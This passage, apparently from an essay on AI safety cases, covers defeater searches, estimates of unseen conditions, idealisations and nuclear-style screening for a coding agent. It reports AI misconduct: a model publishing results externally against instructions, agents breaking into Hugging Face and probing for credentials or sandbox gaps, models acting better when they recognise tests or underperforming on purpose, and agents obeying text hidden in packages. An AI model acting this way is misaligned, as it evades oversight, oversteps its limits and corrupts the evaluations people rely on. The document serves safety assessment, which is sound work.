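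Barrett and colleagues carried out such a search in an August 2026 study of a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots for workplaces shared with people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. They listed 18 defeaters, which they found by checking the logic of the argument, reviewing the doubts that came with the model developer's own safety case, brainstorming as a group, and writing the case itself. They also searched the argument for simplifications they could defend as close enough to the truth, but they could defend none of the four they tested. Three became defeaters, including the assumption that a scheming agent can only cause harm if it has both stealth and an awareness of its situation. A later version of the case had already replaced the fourth.

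Gohar and colleagues want authors to record how they found each defeater, so that a reviewer can tell whether the search was systematic or opportunistic. This is worth adding to the assumption register too, because a reviewer who sees that every entry came from one brainstorm knows which searches nobody has tried. They also recommend keeping the arguments that a team considered and rejected, which saves the next team from guessing whether anyone thought of them.

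Several groups have tried using language models to find defeaters. In *CoDefeater* (2024), GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had found, missed fewer than 15%, and produced five new ones. The ones it missed tended to challenge implicit assumptions, and these are also the hardest for people to notice. In Viger's trial, eight practitioners used a model while they developed safety cases. They adopted about 32% of its suggestions, and only about 5% could not be fixed. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from the practitioners, so both searches were needed.

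Graydon and Lehman, two safety researchers at NASA, surveyed 14 works on the subject in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) and concluded that none had demonstrated that the models are effective. Many of the tests checked whether a model could reproduce examples from academic papers published before its training data was collected, so the model may have memorized them. The examples were also far smaller than a real safety case. They add that some published "defeaters" are ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which a normal safety analysis should find anyway. They suggest comparing the models with a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common defeaters for people to work through.

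There is also little agreement on what counts as a good defeater. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined the scores that two safety experts had given to 171 defeaters from a language model. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

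The experts gave the same score to the "why" part of 42 of the 75 defeaters (56%) for a car's cruise control. But both gave high scores so often that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest kappa for any part was 0.442. Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training a classifier on the cases where the experts agreed. This makes the scores more consistent, but it cannot show that a highly rated defeater describes something that will happen.

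These trials used models one or more generations old, and current models may well find more, but the objection about remembered examples would apply at least as strongly to a newer model with more training data. Viger's practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after their own first pass, when an irrelevant suggestion just takes some time to read. The order matters because a team that begins with the model's list may stop thinking when the list ends, which is close to what Graydon and Lehman fear.

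### Comparing with another field

People who have worked on the same system for months tend to overlook the same conditions. One remedy is to take a list of failures from a field with a similar problem and look for each entry's counterpart in the safety case. If an entry has no counterpart, either there is a reason it does not apply or the safety case has a gap.

Barrett and colleagues did this with guidance on insider risk from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, reasoning that a scheming AI agent somewhat resembles a disloyal employee. Sabotage was important in both the guidance and the RobotCorp case. But the case did not cover the possibility that the agent might influence employees for the worse, teach skills to an employee who already meant harm, or help an outsider get into the company's systems. It put little weight on leaks of commercial secrets and included almost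 nothing on motivation, which the guidance lists with capability and opportunity as a precursor of harmful behaviour.

The comparison exposed pathways missing from the case even after the team had analysed the risk pathways, brainstormed defeaters and checked the argument for internal coherence, which makes the result more impressive. One pathway was missing because the RobotCorp case left misuse by people to a separate safety case. The researchers acknowledge that in real engineering these omissions might mean the team had focused on the wrong pathways. But this was one trial by a team of four over 12 weeks, with a fictional company and no time to follow up the findings, so nobody knows how many of the missing pathways would have mattered.

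The same guidance could help the hypothetical company extend its register, which covers credentials that the agent holds, inherits or finds, but not ones it asks for. An insider would often ask for a credential. A user who wants to finish a task might paste a production password into the session because the agent says it cannot continue without one, and the company should check how often this happens.

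The comparison with disloyal employees misses conditions that have no human counterpart. A disloyal employee cannot run as a thousand copies or change a codebase faster than colleagues can read it. Barrett and colleagues list this difference in speed and volume among their defeaters. A second comparison, for instance with automated trading, might cover speed better.

### Learning from use

Developers can also learn from real use. OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model is the clearest published example. During limited internal use, the model kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. In one case, it published results outside the company despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI also found sequences of steps that could each look acceptable on their own but together led to an outcome nobody would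 have approved.

The evaluations had mainly left out duration. They covered single actions and short tasks, but the failures developed over hours of work. OpenAI paused access and built adversarial evaluations from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. It also replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay was inexact because the model does not always make the same choices and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly.

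Records of use can reveal conditions that no analyst would have imagined, so searching them is the only method that does not depend on foresight. However, a condition must occur before anyone can find it this way. That is acceptable when the first occurrence does little damage and someone is watching, as with a small internal release that the company can pause, but it is a poor way to discover a condition that causes a catastrophe the first time. Evaluations built from incidents also concentrate on failures that have already happened, and OpenAI says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. The company published no count of sessions or of distinct failures, so outsiders cannot estimate how many kinds of failure it had yet to see.

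### Estimating what is still unseen

With such counts, an estimate is possible. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose the hypothetical company samples n customer sessions and sorts them by condition type, for example by the combination of permissions, tools and session length. Let s be the number of types that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of further sessions that will show a new type is:

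estimated unseen share = s / n

If 14 condition types each appeared exactly once in 2,000 sampled sessions, about 0.7% of further sessions (14/2,000) should show a type the company has not seen.

To see why this works, take any one session out of the sample and ask whether its type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 1,999. It would be new if its type appears nowhere else, and this is true of exactly 14 sessions. The estimate also errs slightly on the high side on average. If type i has probability pᵢ in each session, then:

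expected value of s/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

expected unseen share = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Each term in the first sum is at least as large as the matching term in the second, because it has one fewer factor of (1 − pᵢ).

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends this estimate for deciding when to release software. Despite the title, a single estimate can fall below the true value. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, the average estimate was always at least as high as the average true value, but individual estimates reached the true value only 53% of the time with samples of 25 reports and 89% of the time with samples of 100. A company that tests once gets one sample, so it needs to add a margin to the estimate. In the example, the 14 could easily have been 10 or 18 by chance.

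The estimate measures how often unseen types of session occur, but not how often they lead to harm. After the sessions it tested, the hypothetical company has 1 harm per 100,000 sessions left in its budget. If 0.7% of sessions are of unseen types, they stay within that remainder only if fewer than 1 in 700 of them lead to serious harm. Among sessions with live write access, 1 in 20 do. The company therefore has to either sample more sessions or restrict the agent to the types it has already seen.

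All of this assumes that the sessions are independent draws from one fixed population and that future sessions will come from the same population. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the choice of sample can matter. In its example, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its overall accuracy is 94% on a sample that is nine-tenths cats and 86% on one that is nine-tenths dogs. With the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%.

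The same problem affects the count of unseen types. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the estimate to software testing, using test inputs as samples to estimate the chance that the next test would show something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that this differs from the chance that the next user will meet something new. The hypothetical company must therefore sample customer sessions rather than its own tests. It should also use automatic logs instead of problem reports, because people tend to report a problem once however many users it affects. Nearly every type would then appear exactly once in the reports, and the estimate would be far too high.

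Even a good sample goes out of date. If the company samples sessions from web developers and later signs up many hospitals, the 0.7% may describe only a minority of its customers. Sessions from one customer also resemble each other, so 2,000 sessions from 20 customers contain much less information than 2,000 sessions from 2,000 customers. An adversary completely breaks the assumption that sessions are drawn at random, by looking for untested conditions and repeatedly using any harmful one they find. The agent can have a similar effect if it changes its own environment as it works.

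For lists that people write, the overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many conditions are missing. Suppose one team finds 20 conditions, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's conditions. If it also found half of all conditions, there are about 30 in total. The two teams found 25 between them, so about 5 are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they tend to miss the same conditions, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

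No method can prove that a list of conditions is complete. A condition that holds in 1 session in 100,000 has a 98% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,000, so its absence from the sample is only weak evidence that it never occurs. A condition can also be present in the data without anyone recognising it. If the logs do not record whether a database is live, the company will file a session with live access under a type it already knows, and counting more sessions will not reveal the mistake.

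The RobotCorp case originally included the claim that its authors had identified all residual risks. Barrett and colleagues list as a defeater the possibility that continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. They rate its severity as high and add that neither more evidence nor better arguments can resolve it. Safety case writers can defend a more modest claim. They can state which searches they carried out, who did them and when, what each one found that the others missed, and what share of further sessions they expect to be of a new type.

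## Judging whether an idealisation is close enough to the truth

Once a company has listed the assumptions its argument rests on, it has to decide which ones it can accept. Some are idealisations, such as the frozen toolset. The company cannot remove every idealisation, because an argument that described the deployment in full detail would be as hard to follow as the deployment itself. It therefore needs a way to tell harmless idealisations from those that hide a danger.

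### Felicitous falsehoods

Astronomers often calculate a planet's orbit as if the planet were a single point, because its size makes almost no difference to the orbit. The philosopher Catherine Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls such an assumption a felicitous falsehood, meaning that it is false but true enough for its purpose.

In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that scientists should leave out some details, because too much detail hides patterns. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and ignores the forces between its molecules. If its predictions hold, the user learns that these forces hardly matter in that gas at that pressure. A more exact equation with a long series of extra terms would make this harder to see. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose account Elgin discusses, gives a simpler condition, which is that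 an inaccuracy is harmless if it concerns something that makes no difference to the question.

Whether an omitted detail makes a difference depends on the question. Treating a planet as a point works for calculating its orbit but not for working out whether a spacecraft will hit it. In Elgin's example, economists can treat car buyers as perfectly rational because individual quirks cancel out in total sales, but a psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars can't, because those quirks are what she is studying.

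Elgin also points out that "approximately true" covers several things. A model can be slightly wrong in every case, right in nearly every case with a few outliers, or wrong about individuals but right about the total. Scientists can often ignore the outliers, but a safety case can't leave them out if they contain most of the harm, as the sessions with write access do. Errors about individual sessions don't cancel out either, because an unusually careful session doesn't restore a database the agent deleted in another.

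Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, argue against the conclusion that science accepts falsehoods. They think this conclusion comes from reading models literally, which scientists need not do. Whether or not they are right, a safety case should state which features of the simplified system it claims the real one shares. For example, "The agent has a fixed set of tools" could mean that updates never add a tool, or only that they never add a dangerous one, and these claims need different evidence.

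### Three verdicts and a trial

Bloomfield (*Understanding*, April 2026) brought Elgin's idea into safety cases. He argues that hazard analyses, system diagrams and risk models are all selective, and that their value depends on whether they support sound judgement rather than on completeness. A safety case can justify a simplification with a side-claim, a statement attached to a step of the argument to explain why that step is legitimate.

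In August, Barrett and colleagues, including Bloomfield, turned this into a procedure. Analysts look for places where the argument replaces the real system with something simpler, and classify each simplification in one of three ways. It is an acceptable idealisation if it is untrue but evidence shows that it is true enough for the decision. It is a useful assumption if the authors accept it so that the reasoning can proceed, whether or not it is true. Otherwise it is a defeater. In the hypothetical deployment, the frozen toolset might be an acceptable idealisation, "nobody has stolen the weights" is a useful assumption, and "the agent has no live write access" is a defeater.

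Barrett and colleagues reserve the name "felicitous falsehood" for inaccuracies that improve understanding. The frozen toolset would fail that standard even if it did no harm, because its only merit is that it makes testing practical. Frigg and Nguyen quote a weaker definition from Elgin's 2017 book, which describes a felicitous falsehood as "an inaccurate representation whose inaccuracy does not undermine its epistemic function". This definition suits safety cases better, because the readers of a safety case need to know that a simplification does not change the answer, but do not need it to improve their understanding.

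None of the four simplifications in the RobotCorp trial qualified as an acceptable idealisation. They came from Google DeepMind's safety case, which RobotCorp had considered reusing for its own coding agent.

| Simplification | Main problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's stealth is equivalent to human stealth | An AI may use strategies that have no human counterpart | Defeater |
| Situational awareness has three parts: knowing facts about language models and their oversight, using those facts, and seeking new information about its own deployment | Nobody had shown that the list was complete | Defeater |
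| A scheming model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause unacceptable harm | Some routes to harm may need neither | Defeater |
| Oversight that works on employees works equally well on an AI | Nobody could measure whether it was true | Superseded |

An earlier review, by Barrett and colleagues in April, found little support for these premises. Google DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples" for its claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. When the reviewers looked for these, they found a short paragraph that amounted to an intuitive analogy. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents count against the claim, since in both a single faulty change did enormous damage although nobody was hiding anything. The reviewers also concluded that the sources cited on situational awareness showed only that it comes in degrees and matters for safety,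 not that severe harm requires it.

The simplification about oversight failed in a different way. It contained no quantity, so the RobotCorp team found it hard to prove wrong and decided that it offered no protection. They replaced it with a claim about a detection rate, the share of deliberately planted harmful code changes that the company's checks catch before the code is merged, at a false-alarm rate developers can tolerate. This claim could turn out to be false, so evidence for it would be informative.

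The result of none out of four comes from one safety case, and a defeater means that a statement lacks support, which doesn't prove it false. The same team was much more lenient when it sketched a safety-case version of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with current techniques would lead to human extinction. All four simplifications the team examined there qualified, although one had a possible defeater. One of the other three was that AIs trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) "should be modelled as having the goal of power-seeking".

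Oddly, simplifications about machines nobody has built did better than those about an existing model. Some of the difference is due to wording, because "should be modelled as" is a weaker claim than "is", and some to the second exercise being only a sketch. But the difference also suggests that "true enough" is too loose a standard to apply without further tests. Two useful tests are to ask which way an idealisation distorts the result, and how large the distortion must be to change the verdict.

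### The direction of error

Suppose evaluators want to know how much a malicious user could achieve with a model, and they switch off its refusals and filters for the test. The result will overstate the risk from users who face those safeguards. If the model gives little help even without them, the company can be fairly confident that the risk of misuse is low. If it gives a lot of help, the company still doesn't know what a user could achieve with the safeguards on.

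By contrast, a short time limit or a small set of tools understates what the model can do. A success in such a test is informative, but a failure may only mean that the model needed another hour or a web browser. Barrett and colleagues record a similar doubt about the evidence in the RobotCorp case, because a scaffold, tools, memory and accumulated context might make the deployed agent stealthier than the tested model. They rate the severity of the doubt as high.

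Whether an idealisation is cautious depends on the claim as well as on the test. Switching the safeguards off is cautious for ordinary users, but it leaves no margin for a thief with a copy of the weights, who would run the model without safeguards anyway. An idealisation can even be cautious for one claim and optimistic for another. If the hypothetical company gives its agent write access to a realistic copy of a live system in every test session, when only one session in a thousand would involve such access in real use, the test overstates how often the agent can do damage. That makes it cautious for a claim about the overall harm rate. It is probably optimistic for a claim that human reviewers will notice a dangerous change, because reviewers who see live changes in every session will be looking out for them.

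Whether the power-seeking assumption is cautious also depends on the argument it is used in. RobotCorp's safety case argues for deployment, so it is cautious to assume that the agent is misaligned and rely on controls to catch what it does. In an argument for banning superintelligence, assuming that AIs seek power favours the conclusion. The assumption therefore needs stronger evidence in the second argument, but it was judged more leniently there.

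Evaluators can't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel out unless they have measured them. For example, if a test turns off a model's safeguards and limits it to ten minutes, the first condition overstates the risk in use and the second understates it, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that risk. The evaluators can fix this by extending the time limit until more time no longer helps the model, which leaves only the error that overstates the risk.

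### Finding the value at which the verdict changes

An idealisation that understates the risk may still be acceptable if the error is small. A sensitivity analysis can check this by finding the break-even value, at which the verdict changes, and comparing it with the value the company expects.

For an excluded condition, the verdict changes when the total risk equals the budget. Write e for the exposure, r for the in-scope harm rate, h for the conditional harm rate and B for the budget. The deployment stays within its budget if:

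(1 − e) × r + e × h ≤ B

Solving for e gives e ≤ (B − r) / (h − r). When r is tiny compared with h, leaving it out of the denominator makes almost no difference, so:

tolerable exposure = (budget − in-scope rate) / conditional harm rate

After subtracting the in-scope rate, the hypothetical company has 1 in 100,000 left in its budget, so the exposure it can tolerate depends on how often write access leads to serious harm.

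| Sessions with write access that end in serious harm | Tolerable exposure | Actual exposure (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times too high |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 times too high |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | At the limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | A tenth of the limit |

At the actual conditional harm rate of 1 in 20, "no live write access" is not close enough to the truth. Any conditional harm rate above 1 in 100 gives the same result, so the company could have reached this conclusion with much rougher figures. A company that knows nothing about the conditional harm rate can assume that harm is certain and use the first row. Rules for setting rare conditions aside often start from this cautious assumption.

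The frozen toolset needs a different calculation because it is slightly wrong in nearly every session. The company needs to estimate how much the weekly updates multiply the in-scope harm rate. If nothing else uses the remaining budget, the rate can double before the verdict changes. Measuring the increase directly would take hundreds of thousands of sessions because serious harms are so rare. The company could instead compare how often the agent attempts a destructive command with the old and new tools. That takes far fewer sessions, but it relies on another idealisation, that attempts and serious harms rise together.

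Several idealisations can each be close enough to the truth on their own but not in combination. If three of them each raise the harm rate by 40%, each stays well within the permitted doubling, but together they raise it to about 2.7 times the original rate (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). This is a numerical reason for the principle, which Bloomfield takes from Elgin, that people should judge an account as a whole instead of sentence by sentence. The company therefore has to divide the remaining budget among its idealisations before it judges any of them.

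### When a model recognises a test

Nearly every evaluation report relies on the idealisation that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Bloomfield, again following Elgin, explains that a fabric swatch is good evidence of the roll's colour because the swatch has that colour itself. Similarly, a test session is good evidence of how an agent behaves in use only if the agent behaves the same way in the session.

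Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have found that frontier models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test, and in several experiments models behaved better when they appeared to believe they were being tested. How often models recognise a test varies by model and by test, and counting written remarks probably underestimates it, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Barrett and colleagues cite the stealth and situational awareness of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in, and expect that safety arguments based on a model's inability to cause harm will soon fail for the most capable systems.

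The most worrying errors are underestimates. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the measured harm rate will be too low, and if it deliberately underperforms, its abilities will look weaker than they are. A test can also overestimate harm, because a model that believes nothing real is at stake might take a destructive step that it would avoid in a customer's system. Evaluators therefore cannot assume they know the direction of the error.

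A simple calculation indicates how much recognition a result can survive. Suppose the agent recognises a share w of the test sessions and causes no harm in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in use. Then:

harm rate in tests = (1 − w) × harm rate in use

harm rate in use = harm rate in tests / (1 − w)

If the hypothetical agent recognised 20% of its test sessions, the bound of 1 in 100,000 would become 1.25 in 100,000 for in-scope sessions in use. At 50% it would reach 2 in 100,000 and use up the whole budget, even without any write access. At 90% it would be 10 in 100,000. If the agent recognised every test, the tests would provide no evidence about its harm rate in use. The formula holds only if the unrecognised sessions are otherwise typical. That is doubtful if the agent tends to recognise the sessions that offer an opportunity for serious harm.

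Given the evidence from 2025 and 2026, evaluators should treat "the model behaves in tests as it does in use" as a defeater until they have evidence about the particular model and test. Without that evidence, the hypothetical company can still report that the agent caused serious harm in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions under test conditions, and how often it showed signs of recognising a test, but it cannot present the 1 in 100,000 figure as a bound on harm in customers' sessions.

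Some safety arguments depend much less on this idealisation. Barrett and colleagues rate test recognition as a serious doubt about the part of the RobotCorp case that relies on the agent's inability to scheme. They consider it inapplicable to the parts that rely on controls, because the checks examine the code the agent actually writes, however it behaved in an evaluation. This is mostly right, but the checks' detection rate is measured on harmful changes planted by testers, and the measured rate will be too high if the agent can write subtler ones. These parts of the case therefore assume that the testers' changes are as hard to detect as the agent's would be, which the company can at least bring closer to the truth by finding better testers.

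### If every model is false

George Box, the statistician who popularised the saying that all models are wrong, concluded from it that scientists should look for what is importantly wrong, which requires distinguishing important errors from unimportant ones. Without that distinction, the demand to justify every idealisation might seem empty, because no safety case could satisfy it literally and any author could satisfy it with a phrase such as "true enough for our purposes".

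Barrett and colleagues give a more detailed answer. Physicists use point masses and frictionless surfaces even in their simplest calculations. They can trust those calculations because they know how large the error is and when the idealisation breaks down, and can check both against the real system. When a system exists but can't be tested exhaustively, such as a deployed AI agent, evaluators know the error only within the range they have tested. Beyond that range, they have to argue from similar systems and from theory. A user of the ideal gas law can say that it becomes unreliable at high pressure, and people writing a safety case should be able to say something comparable about each of their idealisations.

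The demand can still become a formality if assessors write "true enough" beside every entry. Bloomfield warns of the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. One safeguard is to record, in each idealisation's row of the assumption register, the direction of its error and the break-even value next to the best estimate of the actual value. Where nobody can supply numbers, the authors can name an observation that would change their verdict. If they cannot think of one, the idealisation has the same fault as the oversight assumption that the RobotCorp team withdrew.

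## Deciding when a rare condition must be bounded or tested

A deployed agent can meet far more untested conditions than a company can afford to study. The assumption register for the hypothetical coding agent, for example, might have a hundred rows. Engineers in older industries deal with this by screening, which means setting a condition aside without detailed analysis because a cautious estimate of its risk is small enough. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Ravindra and Banon describe how analysts first consider all external events, such as earthquakes and floods, and then use screening criteria to pick out the significant ones for detailed study. If someone leaves a condition off the list because it seems too unlikely to mention, it never gets an estimate and nobody can check the judgement.

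### The screening rule

For each condition, the company multiplies a cautious value of the exposure by a cautious value of the conditional harm rate. It adds up the products for everything it wants to set aside and compares the sum with a reserve, a part of the risk budget that it keeps for this purpose. With e for exposure, h for conditional harm rate and R for the reserve, the rule is:

e₁ × h₁ + e₂ × h₂ + … + eₖ × hₖ ≤ R

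In the hypothetical example, the reserve is 2 in a million sessions, a tenth of the total budget of 2 in 100,000. The bound for in-scope sessions takes up half the budget, or 10 in a million. That leaves 8 in a million for idealisations and for conditions that the company has examined in detail.

The company should group conditions that have the same cause before it compares their products with the reserve, and it should keep a running total of the risk from the conditions it sets aside. If it only checked each condition separately, small risks could add up unnoticed. Ten conditions that each add 0.5 serious harms per million sessions would all pass, but together they add 5 per million, two and a half times the reserve. An analyst could also hide a large risk by dividing it up. Live write access adds 50 serious harms per million sessions, but if it were split into 50 equally risky rows, one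 for each type of database, each row would add only 1 per million.

The sum still does not understate harm when conditions overlap, because a harmful session that meets two of them counts twice. This is true only if each harm rate covers every session in which the condition holds, including those where something else has also gone wrong. If an analyst estimates the harm from a storage fault by assuming that everything else works, the estimate leaves out the worst sessions. Nuclear analysts face the same problem when, for example, a flood follows an earthquake. *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards* (Choi, Itoi and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for such combinations as increasingly important for understanding where a plant is vulnerable.

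Analysts can use less cautious values if they are willing to do more work. A draft of the NRC's *NUREG-1855, Revision 1*, a guide to handling uncertainty in nuclear risk assessments, distinguishes bounding, conservative and realistic analyses. A bounding analysis sets the probability that a plant operator makes a mistake to 1, while a conservative one might use 0.3. Analysts can start with the bounding value and stop if the condition passes. If it fails, they can try a less extreme value, but they need evidence for it.

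A bounding analysis must cover the worst credible outcome as well as the highest credible frequency. The NRC gives the example of a pipe-break analysis that is not bounding because it considers only breaks between 8 and 24 inches across, and a larger break could be worse.

### Thresholds in nuclear power and aviation

US nuclear regulators have accepted numerical screening criteria for decades. Most of these criteria concern core damage, meaning overheating that severely damages the reactor's fuel.

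| What analysts may set aside | Threshold | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start an accident | Less than 1 in 10 million per year | It is not a high-consequence event, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel |
| The same, for a plant with enough backup | Less than 1 in a million per year | Core damage would require two sets of safety equipment to fail independently of the event |
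| An external hazard | Core damage in less than 1 in a million per year | The analysis is demonstrably conservative |
| An external hazard, by another route | The hazard that the design allows for occurs in less than 1 in 100,000 per year | It would damage the core in fewer than 1 in 10 cases |
| An area exposed to internal flooding | Core damage in less than 1 in a billion per year | The conditional probability of core damage is a bounding value |
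| A fire compartment | Core damage in less than 1 in 10 million per year, and a large early release of radioactivity in less than 1 in 100 million | All the compartments set aside add up to less than 10% of the total risk from internal fires |

The criteria for starting events and flood areas come from the 2009 edition of a standard by two American engineering societies, ASME and ANS, which the NRC cites in its draft. The societies have since published revisions, including the *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). The criteria for external hazards are in the NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*. EPRI, the industry's research institute, points out in *Screening and Prioritization* that the two routes for external hazards lead to the same limit, because 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 10 is 1 in a million.

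Under the NRC's guidance, analysts who screen out a fire compartment by calculation still include its estimated risk in the plant's total, and they reconsider the compartment when they study fires that spread from one room to another.

The thresholds depend on the total risk the regulator accepts. *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) traces the limit of 1 in a million to a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the highest at which a plant may still make voluntary changes based on its risk assessment. A hazard below the limit adds less than 1% of that frequency. For new reactors with a much lower baseline risk, the NRC wants a correspondingly lower threshold, which Fiely and colleagues put at 1 in 100 million per year.

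Fiely and colleagues, who work for Westinghouse, a maker of such reactors, object to the consequences. Their simplified estimates for meteorites of every size add up to about 6 in 100 million per year. The same meteorites would pass at an older plant but fail at a safer one. They argue that the extra analysis takes a lot of effort and has no measurable benefit for public safety.

Whether they are right depends on what the screening is for. If the NRC only wanted to know whether the total risk is acceptable, a safer plant would not need a closer analysis of meteorites. But if it also wants to know where the plant's remaining risk comes from, a hazard that adds several per cent of a small total is worth knowing about. If the hypothetical company only needs to stay within budget, it can keep its reserve fixed even if later versions of the agent become much safer in scope. It should not use the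 screening table to choose what to fix next, because cautious values exaggerate the risk from some conditions far more than others.

Screening decisions also go out of date. The NRC describes a plant whose analysts have screened out tornadoes because barriers protect the equipment from flying debris. If workers temporarily move a barrier, that reason no longer applies. Analysts are expected to walk around the site and confirm the assumptions behind their screening. For an agent, the equivalent is to check the permissions, services and connections in the running deployment instead of relying on the design documents.

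The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a different concept, "practical elimination", for the worst accident sequences, those that could lead to an early or a large release of radioactivity. In a draft of its guide, the IAEA (2022) counts a sequence as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or if people can conclude, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely to arise. The definition contains no number. The concept also requires designers to address what they leave out. For example, the design must keep a reactor's used fuel under water in its storage pool in every relevant state of the plant. Designers may then leave badly damaged fuel in the pool out of the accidents that their safety equipment must handle because, in the IAEA's scheme, they have already dealt with it by preventing it.

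Aircraft regulators require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". European guidance, as quoted by the training company Sassofia (2024), defines this as so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The usual figure is about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Regulators originally wanted system failures to cause no more than about 1 serious accident in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one, so they divided that limit by 100 to get the figure for each condition.

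The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the US aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. For most structural parts of a system, manufacturers can't avoid this requirement by showing that the part resists fatigue and damage, because it may fail for some other reason. Manufacturers also have to establish that a failure is rare before they can rely on its rarity. In its original circular on the subject, the FAA explained that if nobody has shown a failure to be extremely improbable, it may be necessary to demonstrate, by analysis or tests, that the aeroplane can still fly and land safely.

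### Cliff edges

The screening rule uses one harm rate for each condition. This works well if harm rises gradually as the condition gets worse, but sometimes a small change produces a very large rise in harm, which engineers call a cliff edge.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the rare condition was a large tsunami. The ground around the first four reactors was about 10 metres above sea level, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had assessed it for tsunamis of about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011, a major earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and waves of about 14 to 15 metres then reached the plant. Water flooded the buildings that housed most of the emergency generators and electrical panels. Operators could no longer cool the reactors properly, three cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

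The waves were far higher than TEPCO's estimate, so a slightly better estimate would not have saved the plant. The cliff edge was at the height of the ground. A wave just below that height would have damaged pumps on the shore, while a somewhat higher one could also flood the equipment that every other emergency measure depended on. A single average harm rate for all waves above 6 metres would have hidden this difference.

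The IAEA lets designers use less cautious assumptions for accidents more severe than the ones a plant's main safety systems must handle, but designers must still show adequate margins against cliff edges. The hypothetical company can look for cliff edges by moving each operating condition a little past its limit and asking which safeguard would stop working. Suppose the scaffold discards the oldest text once a session reaches a certain length, including the user's ban on changing the database. Sessions slightly longer than the tested ones would seem just as safe until they reached that length. The company should either apply the harm rate from beyond that length to all sessions longer than the tested ones, or end every session well before that length.

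### When rarity does not excuse an exclusion

An exposure describes how often a condition has arisen or is likely to arise by chance, so it is of little use if somebody can cause the condition deliberately. An attacker who finds that an agent obeys text hidden in a software package can put that text into a popular package, and a condition that had never occurred may then hold in thousands of sessions the same day. Khlaaf distinguishes safety engineering, which aims to protect the world from a system, from security engineering, which aims to protect the system from hostile people. She thinks that a threat can count as one kind of hazard, so the results of a security analysis belong in a wider safety assessment. Those results do not include a natural frequency for an attack, however, and she notes that the usual methods of scoring security threats give subjective results. According to Ziosi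 and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems are also immature, because what a system can do depends on its prompts, tools and connections to other systems.

A capable agent can have the same effect without any attacker. If it keeps trying alternatives whenever something blocks its task, it may find a forgotten credential or a sandbox gap that accidents would almost never expose. A fixed chance per session does not describe how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way out. For such conditions, a company can assume the condition will occur, setting the exposure to 1, and examine what the agent or attacker could do, or it can remove the opportunity.

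Failures that seem independent may have a common cause. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 1 session in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1 session in a million. But if all three fail whenever a shared login service is down, and it is down in 1 session in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often. This is why the second threshold in the nuclear table requires the safety equipment to fail independently of the event. Earthquakes are the standard exception because, as the NRC notes, they can break several redundant components at once. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards* (2018) makes a similar point about external hazards in general.

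The IAEA also lists more ordinary causes of common failures, including undetected mistakes in design, manufacturing and maintenance. It recommends diverse equipment where a common failure would have unacceptable results, and does not let designers weaken one layer of protection because there are others behind it. Two monitors built on the same language model are probably not diverse enough, since a command that gets past one will often get past the other.

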